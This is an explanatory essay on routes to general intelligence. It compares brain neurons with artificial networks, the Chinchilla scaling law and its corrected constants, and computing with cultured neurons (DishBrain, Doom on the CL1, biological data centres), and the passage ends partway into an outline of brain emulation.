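# Biological neurons and brain-inspired computing as routes to general intelligence, and the limits set by data and computing power

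## How brains and artificial neural networks differ

The human brain is the only system widely accepted as a general intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts, less than a laptop charger supplies, and learns its skills from a single lifetime of experience, on top of whatever evolution built in. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, take their name and basic unit from the brain, but they run on very different hardware and are trained on far more text than any person could read. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter for building a machine with general intelligence.

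Four proposed routes to general intelligence have serious supporters. The first is to grow living neurons and compute with them directly. The second is to map a brain in detail and simulate it. The third, favored by some neuroscientists and computer scientists, is to work out how the brain learns and use that knowledge to write new algorithms for ordinary chips. The fourth is deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial networks by adjusting their parameters to reduce error. Its supporters expect to reach general intelligence through scale and engineering, without needing to copy the brain.

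General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out most cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. This definition excludes physical skill and does not require any particular mechanism, so a machine could qualify without resembling a brain. Much of the dispute about general intelligence depends on how it is defined. According to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, the research institute Epoch AI's list of its publications, Epoch tested six AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of benchmark results. People who define general intelligence by test scores will interpret those results differently from people who define it by the ability to hold down a job. Including "learn" in the definition also makes sample efficiency relevant, meaning how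 little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell with a branching tree of inputs, the dendrites, and one long output fibre, the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Neurons influence one another through junctions called synapses. When a signal reaches the end of an axon, the axon releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell, and charged atoms flow through them. This raises the receiving cell's voltage at excitatory synapses and lowers it at inhibitory ones. A neuron in the cortex typically has thousands of synapses, and their small effects on its voltage add up while the charge steadily leaks away. If the voltage rises about 15 millivolts above rest, more channels open in a chain reaction and the neuron fires a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about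 a millisecond that travels down the axon to the next synapses, and then the voltage resets.

A standard simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, puts this into one equation:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

V is the voltage, I(t) the total current arriving through the synapses, R the membrane resistance, and τ the time the charge takes to leak away, usually 10 to 20 milliseconds. Whenever V reaches the threshold, the model neuron spikes and V drops back. Two inputs add together if they arrive a millisecond apart, but hardly at all if they arrive a tenth of a second apart, because by then the charge from the first has leaked away. Real neurons are more complicated than this model. For example, single branches of the dendrites can respond nonlinearly. People disagree about how much of that complexity matters for intelligence.

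Synapses change with use. In many parts of the brain, a synapse tends to strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and to weaken if the order is reversed. Chemicals such as dopamine, which some neurons release after an unexpected reward, can determine whether such a change lasts. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, and it makes all these changes as it works, with no separate training phase. Changes at a synapse depend mostly on local activity in the two neurons it joins, plus a few chemical signals that reach many synapses at once. Neuroscientists cannot yet explain how a vast number of these local changes add up to learning a language.

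### Artificial units and how training adjusts them

An artificial unit keeps the summing and drops nearly everything else. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function f:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, roughly imitating a firing threshold. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, the total is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Raising the second weight to 1 makes the output 5. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, but the comparison is loose. The unit's output is a number, which one might read as a firing rate, and the formula does not include time. A weight can change from positive to negative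 during training, whereas a neuron's synapses on other cells mostly stay excitatory or stay inhibitory. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters when they release it.

Training a language model means making it better at predicting text. The model reads text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the larger the error, or loss. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back to the first to compute the gradient ∂L/∂w for every parameter w. This gradient is the rate at which the loss L would change if w rose slightly. Gradient descent then changes each parameter by a small step to lower the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over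 trillions of tokens. Each parameter thus gets a correction calculated from the error of the whole network, whereas no known signal in the brain gives a synapse such a correction so directly.

The usual measure of this arithmetic is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Reading a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working back through the network takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses this approximation. The computation in a training run is a total in FLOP, whereas estimates of what a brain computes are rates in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second.

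### A brain and a frontier model in numbers

The table uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published specifications, because the companies behind the strongest closed models often publish too little for a comparison. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developer estimated that the model's reasoning was about three to six months behind that of the leading models at release.

| | Human brain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Basis of the figures |
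|---|---|---|---|
| Units | about 86 billion neurons | no close counterpart | estimate from tissue samples |
| Adjustable connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active per token | synapses: rough estimate; parameters: developer's count |
| Training data | one lifetime of experience | 33 trillion tokens | developer's count |
| Training computation | no agreed figure | about 10²⁵ FLOP | calculated as 6ND |
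| Power | about 20 watts | depends on the chips that run it | estimate from the brain's use of energy |

Every figure for the brain is an estimate, and the synapse count is the least certain because anatomists count synapses in tiny volumes of tissue and scale up. Even its lower end is some sixty times the parameter count of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some models are larger, and Kimi (2026) describes its K3, released in July, as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters on any one token. For such models, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters in the 6ND formula. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure covers the main training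 run on text but not later fine-tuning.

Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some fifty times the DeepSeek figure, and lists it as the largest training run it knows of. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each number. It labels its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, "low-precision" and its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, "speculative". For some language models with too few published details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it checked this method against models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

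The table's entries for the brain's training data and computation are both heavily disputed. A child hears only a tiny fraction of 33 trillion words, but also sees, touches and acts, and there is no agreed way to convert that experience into tokens. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough, while the published estimates collected in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

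### The scaling law

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Until 2022 most chose the bigger model, following earlier work which implied that ten times the budget should go into a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested this by training over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They also fitted a formula to the results, a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

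$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the average loss per token at the end of training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite training data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

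The constants first published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's model size and computation from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. Fitting these points gave them clearly different constants.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
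|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original constants were wrong because the DeepMind team's fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop before it had found the best fit. The team later confirmed this. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply that a developer should use around 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's two other methods and its own practice. The corrected constants give about 20, which is consistent with both. The standard error on B is large, so the decimals are not very informative.

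Later work mostly supports the advice about proportions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and found that its guidance still held. The exact form of the equation is less certain, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes another that had lower errors in most of its tests. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only if the aim is the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train many models on far more tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 tokens per active parameter, or 21 if one counts all its parameters. The law came from models that use every parameter on every token, so it is unclear which count to use.

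### What a binding limit is

A binding limit is an input whose shortage holds progress back, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. DeepMind's Gopher, which predates the 2022 study, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the scaling law with the corrected constants, its limited size adds 0.050 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.132. Ten times the data would lower the loss by 0.075, while ten times the parameters would require the same increase in computation and lower it by only 0.028. Even an infinitely large model trained on those 300 billion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.949. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly as much computation as Gopher had needed to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size and data add nearly equal amounts to its loss, 0.082 and 0.075. Chinchilla beat Gopher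 across a wide range of tasks.

Gopher was trained on too little data by choice, since more text was available, but a developer with more computing power could face a real shortage. Suppose a developer has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and uses all of it on one pass through fresh text with a model that uses all its parameters for every token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best choice is a model of about 2 trillion parameters trained on 41 trillion tokens. If the developer has 100 trillion good tokens, computing power is the limit, and more chips would reduce both penalties by allowing a larger model and more text together. If it has only 10 trillion, data is the limit. Extra chips can then only be used to enlarge the model or repeat the same text, and the loss flattens towards E + B/D^β, with D fixed at 10 trillion.

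The constants apply only to the transformer networks of 2022 trained on DeepMind's text, and a better method would change them. Kimi claims that changes to architecture, data and training recipe made K3 turn computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. A learner that needed as little data as a child would have a much smaller data penalty at the same D, so a shortage of text would limit it far less. The formula also predicts only loss on text, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar job.

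## Computing with living neurons

Computing with brain cells would be the most direct way to get the brain's low power use and its ability to learn from little data. Researchers can make large numbers of human neurons by turning cells from a little donated blood or skin into stem cells and growing neurons from those. In a dish, the neurons form synapses and begin to fire on their own. Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that sells computers containing such cells, claims on its website that they need minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks.

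Supporters of this route think engineers should use the learning machinery that evolution has already produced. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, had expected his theories of how neurons organise themselves to lead to better neuromorphic chips, which are silicon chips whose circuits imitate neurons. When Cortical Labs put living cells on a chip instead, he told Fortune (2020) that this was the right way to make the ideas work in practice. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, argues in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that a neuron is more complex than a transistor because it can hold at least three interacting states at once, whereas a transistor is either on or off. His argument compares single components, but a chip with billions of transistors can simulate equations with as many interacting variables as a programmer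 likes, so any advantage of real neurons has to lie in doing the same work more efficiently.

A related research programme uses organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of brain cells grown from stem cells. Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University and other researchers set it out in 2023 under the name "organoid intelligence". They want to use living cells' ability to learn from few examples and adapt in real time on little energy, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. The Swiss company FinalSpark runs a platform of 16 organoids that researchers can use remotely. The company says its processors need about a million times less energy than digital chips, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026). Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*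 that a general intelligence made of living cells might in theory arrive before an artificial one.

### A closed loop, step by step

Cultured neurons have controlled machines and simulations for more than twenty years. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, traces the field to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which built robots controlled by rat neurons from about 1999. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida had 25,000 rat neurons fly a simulated F-22 fighter. Most of the recent claims go back to DishBrain, the system with which Kagan and colleagues connected cultures to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, where a player moves a paddle up and down to meet a bouncing ball. The loop between the game and the cells worked like this:

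1. The team placed about a million cortical cells on a multi-electrode array, a chip surface that stimulates cultured neurons and records their activity. The cells came from mouse embryos or from human stem cells. They grew into a flat layer, so these cultures were not organoids.
2. Eight electrodes formed a sensory area. The choice of electrode encoded the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, encoded its horizontal position.
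3. Software read the voltages on the chip 20,000 times a second and counted a spike wherever the signal stood out clearly from the background noise. The team had marked out other parts of the chip as motor regions. More spikes in some of them moved the paddle up, and more in the others moved it down.
4. After a hit, all eight sensory electrodes together gave a regular burst of 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they gave pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. The game then restarted with the ball moving in a random direction.
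5. The stimulation changed with the game about five milliseconds after the spikes that moved the paddle, so the cells received the consequences of their own activity almost at once.

A culture has no built-in reason to hit the ball. The team relied on Friston's free energy principle, a theory on which living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If a system's internal model gives an input s the probability p(s), the surprise of that input is

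$$S = -\ln p(s)$$

An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. According to the theory, the system minimizes variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by improving its predictions or by acting so that predictable inputs arrive more often. No model can predict random pulses, so the cells should reduce their surprise by hitting the ball.

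### What the Pong cultures learned

Kagan and colleagues compared 399 sessions of 20 minutes. They measured the average number of hits before a miss and checked whether it was higher in the last 15 minutes than in the first five.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 11 cultures receiving the game signals | 138 | yes |
| Mouse neurons | 9 cultures receiving the game signals | 101 | yes |
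| Resting cultures | living neurons receiving no signals | 42 | no |
| Empty chips | electrical noise on chips without cells | 80 | no |
| Simulation | random noise generated in software | 38 | no |

The controls rule out several simple explanations. The resting cultures fired and moved the paddle without improving, so spontaneous activity alone did not produce the gain. The empty chips did not play well, which rules out pulses leaking across the chip and pushing the paddle the right way. Electrically inactive cells of another type did not improve either. More paddle movement does not explain the gain, since the simulated noise moved the paddle most and showed no improvement.

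The cultures still played poorly. The team counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The human cultures also started their sessions significantly worse than the mouse cultures, the empty chips and the simulation, so their improvement looks larger than their final lead over the controls.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals after hits and misses, and others received silence of the same length instead. For a third group, a missed ball bounced and play went on, so the cells received only the ball's position. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved significantly during a session. To improve, the cells therefore needed feedback as well as information about the ball.

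It is less clear that predictability caused the effect. The signal after a miss lasted forty times as long as the signal after a hit and had twice the voltage. Strong, prolonged stimulation might disturb a network until it settles into a pattern of activity that triggers less stimulation, whether or not the pulses are predictable. Separating the two explanations would require a miss signal that was just as long and strong but perfectly regular.

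The second experiment also ran over three days. The team found no significant improvement from one day to the next, so any learning within a session did not appear to build up across days.

### Cultures against algorithms

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that cultured neurons learn from little data. The team, which included Cortical Labs staff, compared DishBrain with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by reward. DQN estimates how much reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C and PPO instead adjust the probability of each action directly, and PPO limits how far a single update can change those probabilities.

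A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70 rallies. They trained 150 networks per algorithm, each from a different random start. Over the last 15 minutes, or the equivalent share of the algorithms' training, both human and mouse cultures had significantly longer rallies than all three algorithms. Results on other measures were more mixed, and in one version of the test A2C had significantly more long rallies than the human cultures.

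The team then let the three algorithms continue, and after tens of thousands of rallies all of them overtook the cultures. A culture plays one rally every 17 seconds, so 10,000 rallies would take about two days, well within the life of the cells. Researchers could therefore run the longer contest with living neurons too, and find out whether they keep improving or level off. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that learning over longer periods remains an open question.

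The comparison was harder on the algorithms than the headline result suggests. The team gave them the game in three forms:

- The first was an image of 40 by 40 pixels, but the network received only the difference between the two latest frames. Anything that has not moved, including a paddle at rest, disappears from such an image.
- The second was a list of four numbers for the positions of the ball and paddle, and again the network received only the changes. A network with no memory cannot tell from these whether the paddle is above or below the ball.
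- The third, which the team designed to match the cultures' input most closely, gave the ball's position and left out the paddle. The cultures' signal, as the paper describes it, carried the ball's position relative to the paddle.

The networks for the second and third forms also had no hidden layers, so they could represent only very simple strategies. Every network started untrained, but the 24 cultures played 262 sessions in total, about eleven each. If the cells remembered anything from earlier sessions, they had more than 70 rallies of practice.

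Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only some of the algorithms' settings. They also note that model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of the world and tries out actions in it before taking them, can learn from fewer samples, but none of the three main algorithms they compared with the cells was of this type. They also tested a software agent based on Friston's theory, which learned faster than the standard algorithms. This result weakens the case for living cells somewhat, because it suggests that part of their advantage may come from a learning method that ordinary chips can run.

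In a newer study, *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe had cultures steer a virtual agent across a grid by following a simulated smell. Nobody knows in advance which electrical pulses a culture will respond to usefully, so they treated the choice of signals as an engineering problem. They tested about 1,300 configurations over more than 4,000 hours of interaction, according to New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. Cultures learned consistently under twelve of the configurations, and with these they outperformed standard reinforcement learning given a comparable amount of interaction.

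The twelve configurations that passed are less than 1% of the 1,300. If each configuration tested had a 1% chance of passing by luck, 13 would be expected to pass, so the finding depends on how well the twelve perform when retested on fresh cultures. A fair count of the data needed would also include the 4,000 hours of searching, just as a fair count for software would include the search for good settings.

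### Living tissue as a fixed component

In another family of experiments, the learning takes place in software by design. Reservoir computing feeds a signal into a complicated network, the reservoir, and trains only a simple readout of the network's activity:

$$y(t) = W\,x(t)$$

Here x(t) is a list of the activity on each electrode at time t, y(t) is the output, and W is a table of weights that an ordinary computer adjusts until y(t) is close to the desired answer. The tissue does not have to learn, but it must respond to different inputs in different ways and keep a brief trace of earlier inputs so that the readout can pick out patterns over time.

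Brainoware, which Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington introduced in 2023, uses an organoid as a reservoir. Khajehnejad and colleagues caution that when such systems get better at a task, the improvement is usually in the readout and may not involve any change in the synapses. The same caution applies to later work, such as an experiment at Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate described in Technology Networks' *Researchers Train Living Brain Cells To Perform a Pattern Learning Task*. The researchers guided the growth of rat neurons into modules and continuously corrected the readout while the system ran. The system produced sine waves with periods from 4 to 30 seconds and a chaotic curve called the Lorenz attractor. The team still wants to make the output more stable after training stops.

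Researchers at the University of Bristol converted a touch sensor's readings of Braille letters into pulses, which they sent to organoids of about 10,000 cells. A conventional program then identified each letter from the organoids' response. The program was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three, according to New Atlas. To show that the tissue contributed, one would have to run the same program directly on the sensor readings and get a worse result.

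Researchers at the University of Nebraska used Cortical Labs' machine in the same way to play the racing game Mario Kart. Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*, an Arabic newspaper article based on a report in Nature, says that this cut training from several days to a few minutes. In unpublished follow-up work, the cultures could still play after training on other tasks. That would be useful, but if the skill lies in the readout, a computer can store the weights W in a file. The result would then mainly show that the cells' responses stayed stable enough for those weights to keep working, rather than that the cells remembered the game.

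### Coaching an organoid to balance a pole

A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz tried to change the tissue itself. They connected organoids grown from mouse stem cells to a standard problem in control engineering, in which a cart has to move left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that whenever a series of attempts went worse than the previous average, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate with a high-frequency burst.

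Organoids that received this coaching controlled the pole proficiently in 46% of the test cycles, more than ten times the rate of organoids that received random bursts or no stimulation. The much lower rate with random bursts shows that the choice of neurons to stimulate made a difference, so the algorithm that chose them deserves part of the credit for the learning.

After about 45 minutes without activity, the organoids had returned to baseline. These short-lived changes are enough for a demonstration, but general intelligence requires a learner that can build one skill on another over months and years. The cultures in the Pong experiments did not accumulate learning across days either.

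### Doom and the question of who learned

In February 2026 Cortical Labs published a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a three-dimensional shooting game from 1993. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said the cells played like a beginner and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software, which is far more elaborate than DishBrain's and includes many parts that themselves learn.

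An encoder turns the game picture into stimulation by choosing the electrodes and the strength and frequency of the pulses. The neurons respond, and a decoder turns the spike counts into one of 54 combinations of moves. The PPO algorithm trains both the encoder and the decoder on an ordinary computer. The neurons also receive feedback that depends on the rewards in the game. The encoder, the decoder and the living neurons could therefore each improve.

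Cole raised the problem himself in *doom-neuron*, the notes that accompany his code. During development, a more complex version of the decoder tended to become a "policy head", meaning it began to learn the game by itself. For the video he used a simpler decoder that multiplies the spike counts by weights and adds nothing to the result. He argues that the cells must be doing the learning because all progress stops when the program replaces their spikes with zeros or random numbers. He also reports that rewards still rose after he froze the encoder.

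This argument does not settle the matter, because both tests show only that the software needs a signal that carries information about the game. With Cole's simple decoder, an input of zeros gives every move the same score whatever the weights are, so the player acts at random and cannot improve. Random numbers contain no information about the game, so the decoder cannot learn from them either. An electronic circuit that responded to pulses but never changed could supply that information, and the software around it could learn to play.

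Freezing the encoder is a better test, but the decoder can still learn. The decisive experiment would freeze both and let only the cells change, but Cole reports no such run. The Mintlify documentation for his code lists expected results for the tests with zeros and random numbers, but no measured ones.

Buntz, a journalist at R&D World, ran the code without any living cells, 451 times on a rented graphics chip and 150 times on a laptop. On the graphics chip, 27% of games passed a chosen score when the signal was intact, compared with 7% when it was replaced with random numbers and 8% when it was replaced with zeros. Buntz takes this as evidence that the decoder does not ignore its input, but adds that only a live dish could show whether neurons learn. The test proves little about the cells, since the expected pattern appeared without them. According to Cole's notes, the simulated spikes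 in the development kit were random, which makes it hard to explain why the intact runs did better. The scores also varied greatly between the 15 random starts, each of which had only ten games.

Scientific American reports that neurons combined with software outperformed the algorithm alone. This suggests that the cells contributed, but they could have done so without learning, by transforming the signal in a useful way as a reservoir does. DishBrain is better evidence of learning in neurons because its rules for turning the game into pulses, and the neurons' spikes into movement, stayed the same during play.

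### The CL1 and its data centres

The CL1, the machine used for Doom, keeps its neurons alive for up to six months with pumps, filters, gas mixing and temperature control. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that it costs about $35,000, or $20,000 per unit when bought by the rack. Cortical Labs shipped the first 115 in 2025. Al Bayan reports about 40 customers, including those who use the machines remotely, and some 4,000 people waiting for access.

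In 2026 Cortical Labs began installing its units in what it calls biological data centres. The plan in March was for 120 units in Melbourne and eventually up to 1,000 in Singapore (Tom's Hardware, *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*). By October the Melbourne site was running its 120 units, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). On 6 August Cortical Labs, the National University of Singapore's medical school and the data centre company DayOne presented a first rack of 20 units in Singapore.

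Accounts disagree about how many neurons a unit contains. Tom's Hardware and Nexithon Technologies give 200,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit. Scientific American reports that a unit can house about 800,000 neurons and that 200,000 were used to play Doom, so both figures may be right if the lower one describes typical use and the higher one capacity.

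The partners present the rack as a way to reduce the electricity that AI needs. Cortical Labs says a unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts. The Next Web notes that the announcement gave no benchmark or comparison with silicon on the same task. Without a figure for useful work per watt, the rack's low power use may only reflect its small size.

One can at least compare the power per neuron. A human brain uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, or about 0.23 billionths of a watt each. The table applies both neuron counts to the CL1, at 25 watts and $20,000 per unit.

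| | 200,000 neurons per unit | 800,000 neurons per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Power per neuron | 125 millionths of a watt | 31 millionths of a watt |
| Compared with a brain | about 537,000 times as much | about 134,000 times as much |
| Units needed for 86 billion neurons | 430,000 | 107,500 |
| Power for all those units | 10.8 megawatts | 2.7 megawatts |
| Price of all those units | $8.6 billion | $2.2 billion |

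The comparison is a little unfair, because a brain also depends on a heart and lungs. Counting the whole body, at roughly 100 watts, lowers the ratio for the larger culture to about 27,000. Nearly all of the CL1's power must go to electronics and life support, because 800,000 neurons would need only 0.2 milliwatts at the brain's rate per neuron. Hon Weng Chong, the founder of Cortical Labs, has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which could be true of the cells but not of the machine around them.

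Larger cultures would spread the power needed for life support over more cells. But a unit drawing 25 watts would need about 107 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, to match the brain's power use per neuron.

### Why more neurons would not be enough

A CL1 has more neurons than the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A fly can navigate, find food and court a mate, whereas the cultures struggle with simple games. Much of the difference comes from organisation. A fly's neurons connect in specific circuits shaped by evolution and built with the help of genes. The cells in DishBrain settled at random on the chip and often formed clumps. Kagan and colleagues found that when activity was too uneven across the chip, cultures did no better than the controls. Joining 107,500 such cultures would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but they would lack its regions, layers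 and long-range connections, and nobody knows how to make those form in a dish.

Thicker tissue could hold more complex circuits, but it needs a blood supply. Oxygen and nutrients diffuse only a fraction of a millimetre into living tissue, and cells deeper than that starve. Organoids normally lack the dense network of fine blood vessels that supplies a brain, which limits them to a few millimetres across. To make a large one, engineers would have to grow or build working vessels throughout it.

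Getting information in and out is just as hard. Jacobs reports that the CL1 has 59 electrodes, and Chong describes a chip with 64 in Frazis's *Living computers*. With 800,000 neurons and 59 electrodes, there are more than 13,000 neurons per electrode. Each human optic nerve, by comparison, has about a million fibres. DishBrain's input was even more limited, consisting of eight positions and a pulse rate that could be as low as four pulses a second. A person gets far more information from a glance at a page, and too little input would keep a culture from acquiring general knowledge.

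Anything valuable that a living culture learned could not be copied to another, because no instrument can read the strengths of all its synapses or write them into a second culture. By contrast, a developer can copy a language model's parameters to thousands of machines in minutes, and the copies will behave alike. A culture's learning is lost when its cells die, after at most six months, and the owner has to start again with new cells that connect differently. New cultures also take time to grow. Human neurons that Kagan and colleagues grew by one method did not fire in synchronised bursts until day 73, although another method produced active cells within two to four weeks. A company running 107,500 units would have to grow and train at least 215,000 cultures a year just to replace those that die.

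The same limits make improvement slow. Backpropagation cannot compute a correction for a living synapse, because it needs a formula for how each part affects the output. Cole therefore had to train his encoder by trial and error. Researchers can choose the stimulation and feedback, but they cannot be sure that the cells will change in a helpful way.

### Warnings about claims, and moral status

David Haussler, who took part in the pole-balancing study, said the team aimed to advance brain research and the treatment of neurological disease, not to replace computers or robot controllers with brain tissue. Buntz concluded in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that it was still unproven whether the neurons could ever carry the strategy "instead of just riding along". The word "learn" can also mislead here, since people use it both for changes in living synapses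 and for changes in the software around them.

Cortical Labs' public claims vary. heise online's *CL1 is the first commercial computer with human brain cells* reports that the company expects biological intelligence to overtake AI in the long term. Kagan is more careful in Scientific American, where he calls biological computing a new tool and says a pocket calculator will always beat him at long division. He replies to sceptics that the best reinforcement learning programs still cannot walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of tea. This is a fair point about software, but no neuron culture can do it either. His comparison relies on the abilities of whole human brains, and experiments on cultures have not yet shown that small pieces of tissue share them. The medical case is stronger, because a culture that responds to a task may be better for testing brain disease drugs than one that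 receives no input.

Moral status could limit this route even if the engineering worked. Kagan and colleagues called their cultures sentient in the formal sense of "responsive to sensory impressions", which does not require feeling. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* considers whether such tissue could have experiences, and cites work in which organoids produced electrical activity similar to the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. *Playing Brains* examines the ethics of DishBrain. Kagan says that a culture is less complex than an insect and that it makes no sense to ask whether it likes a game. That is plausible for a flat layer of cells with eight inputs, but it would be harder to say of tissue with the size and structure of a human brain, which a general intelligence built this way might need. No accepted test could show whether that tissue suffered from feedback designed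 to work as a punishment, or whether replacing it after six months amounted to killing someone. Regulators might therefore forbid such tissue well before anyone could build it.

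## Mapping a brain and simulating it

Nobody knows how to make cultured neurons organise themselves into anything like a brain. Brain emulation would instead copy the organisation of an existing brain, by simulating that brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Researchers still measure progress against the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

The main attraction of this route is that people could copy an intelligent system without understanding intelligence. A programmer can run an old game on a new computer by imitating the old chip, without knowing how the game works. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly assume that accurately simulating the brain's parts at some level of detail, perhaps that of neurons and synapses, would also produce thinking. They also assume that those parts are simple enough to model and that some computer will be able to simulate them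 all.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a model that only imitates a brain's outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it had none.

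### From tissue to a running model

1. **Record.** While the animal is alive, researchers record as many of its neurons as they can. They usually add a gene that makes neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope.
2. **Preserve.** After the animal's death, chemicals fix the brain so that its synapses stay in place.
3. **Image.** A machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses.
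4. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people correct the errors, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
5. **Assign dynamics.** Each neuron gets an equation, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire model, and each connection gets a strength.
6. **Simulate and check.** The model receives sensory input, ideally through a simulated body. Researchers compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's, including what happens when they switch particular neurons off.

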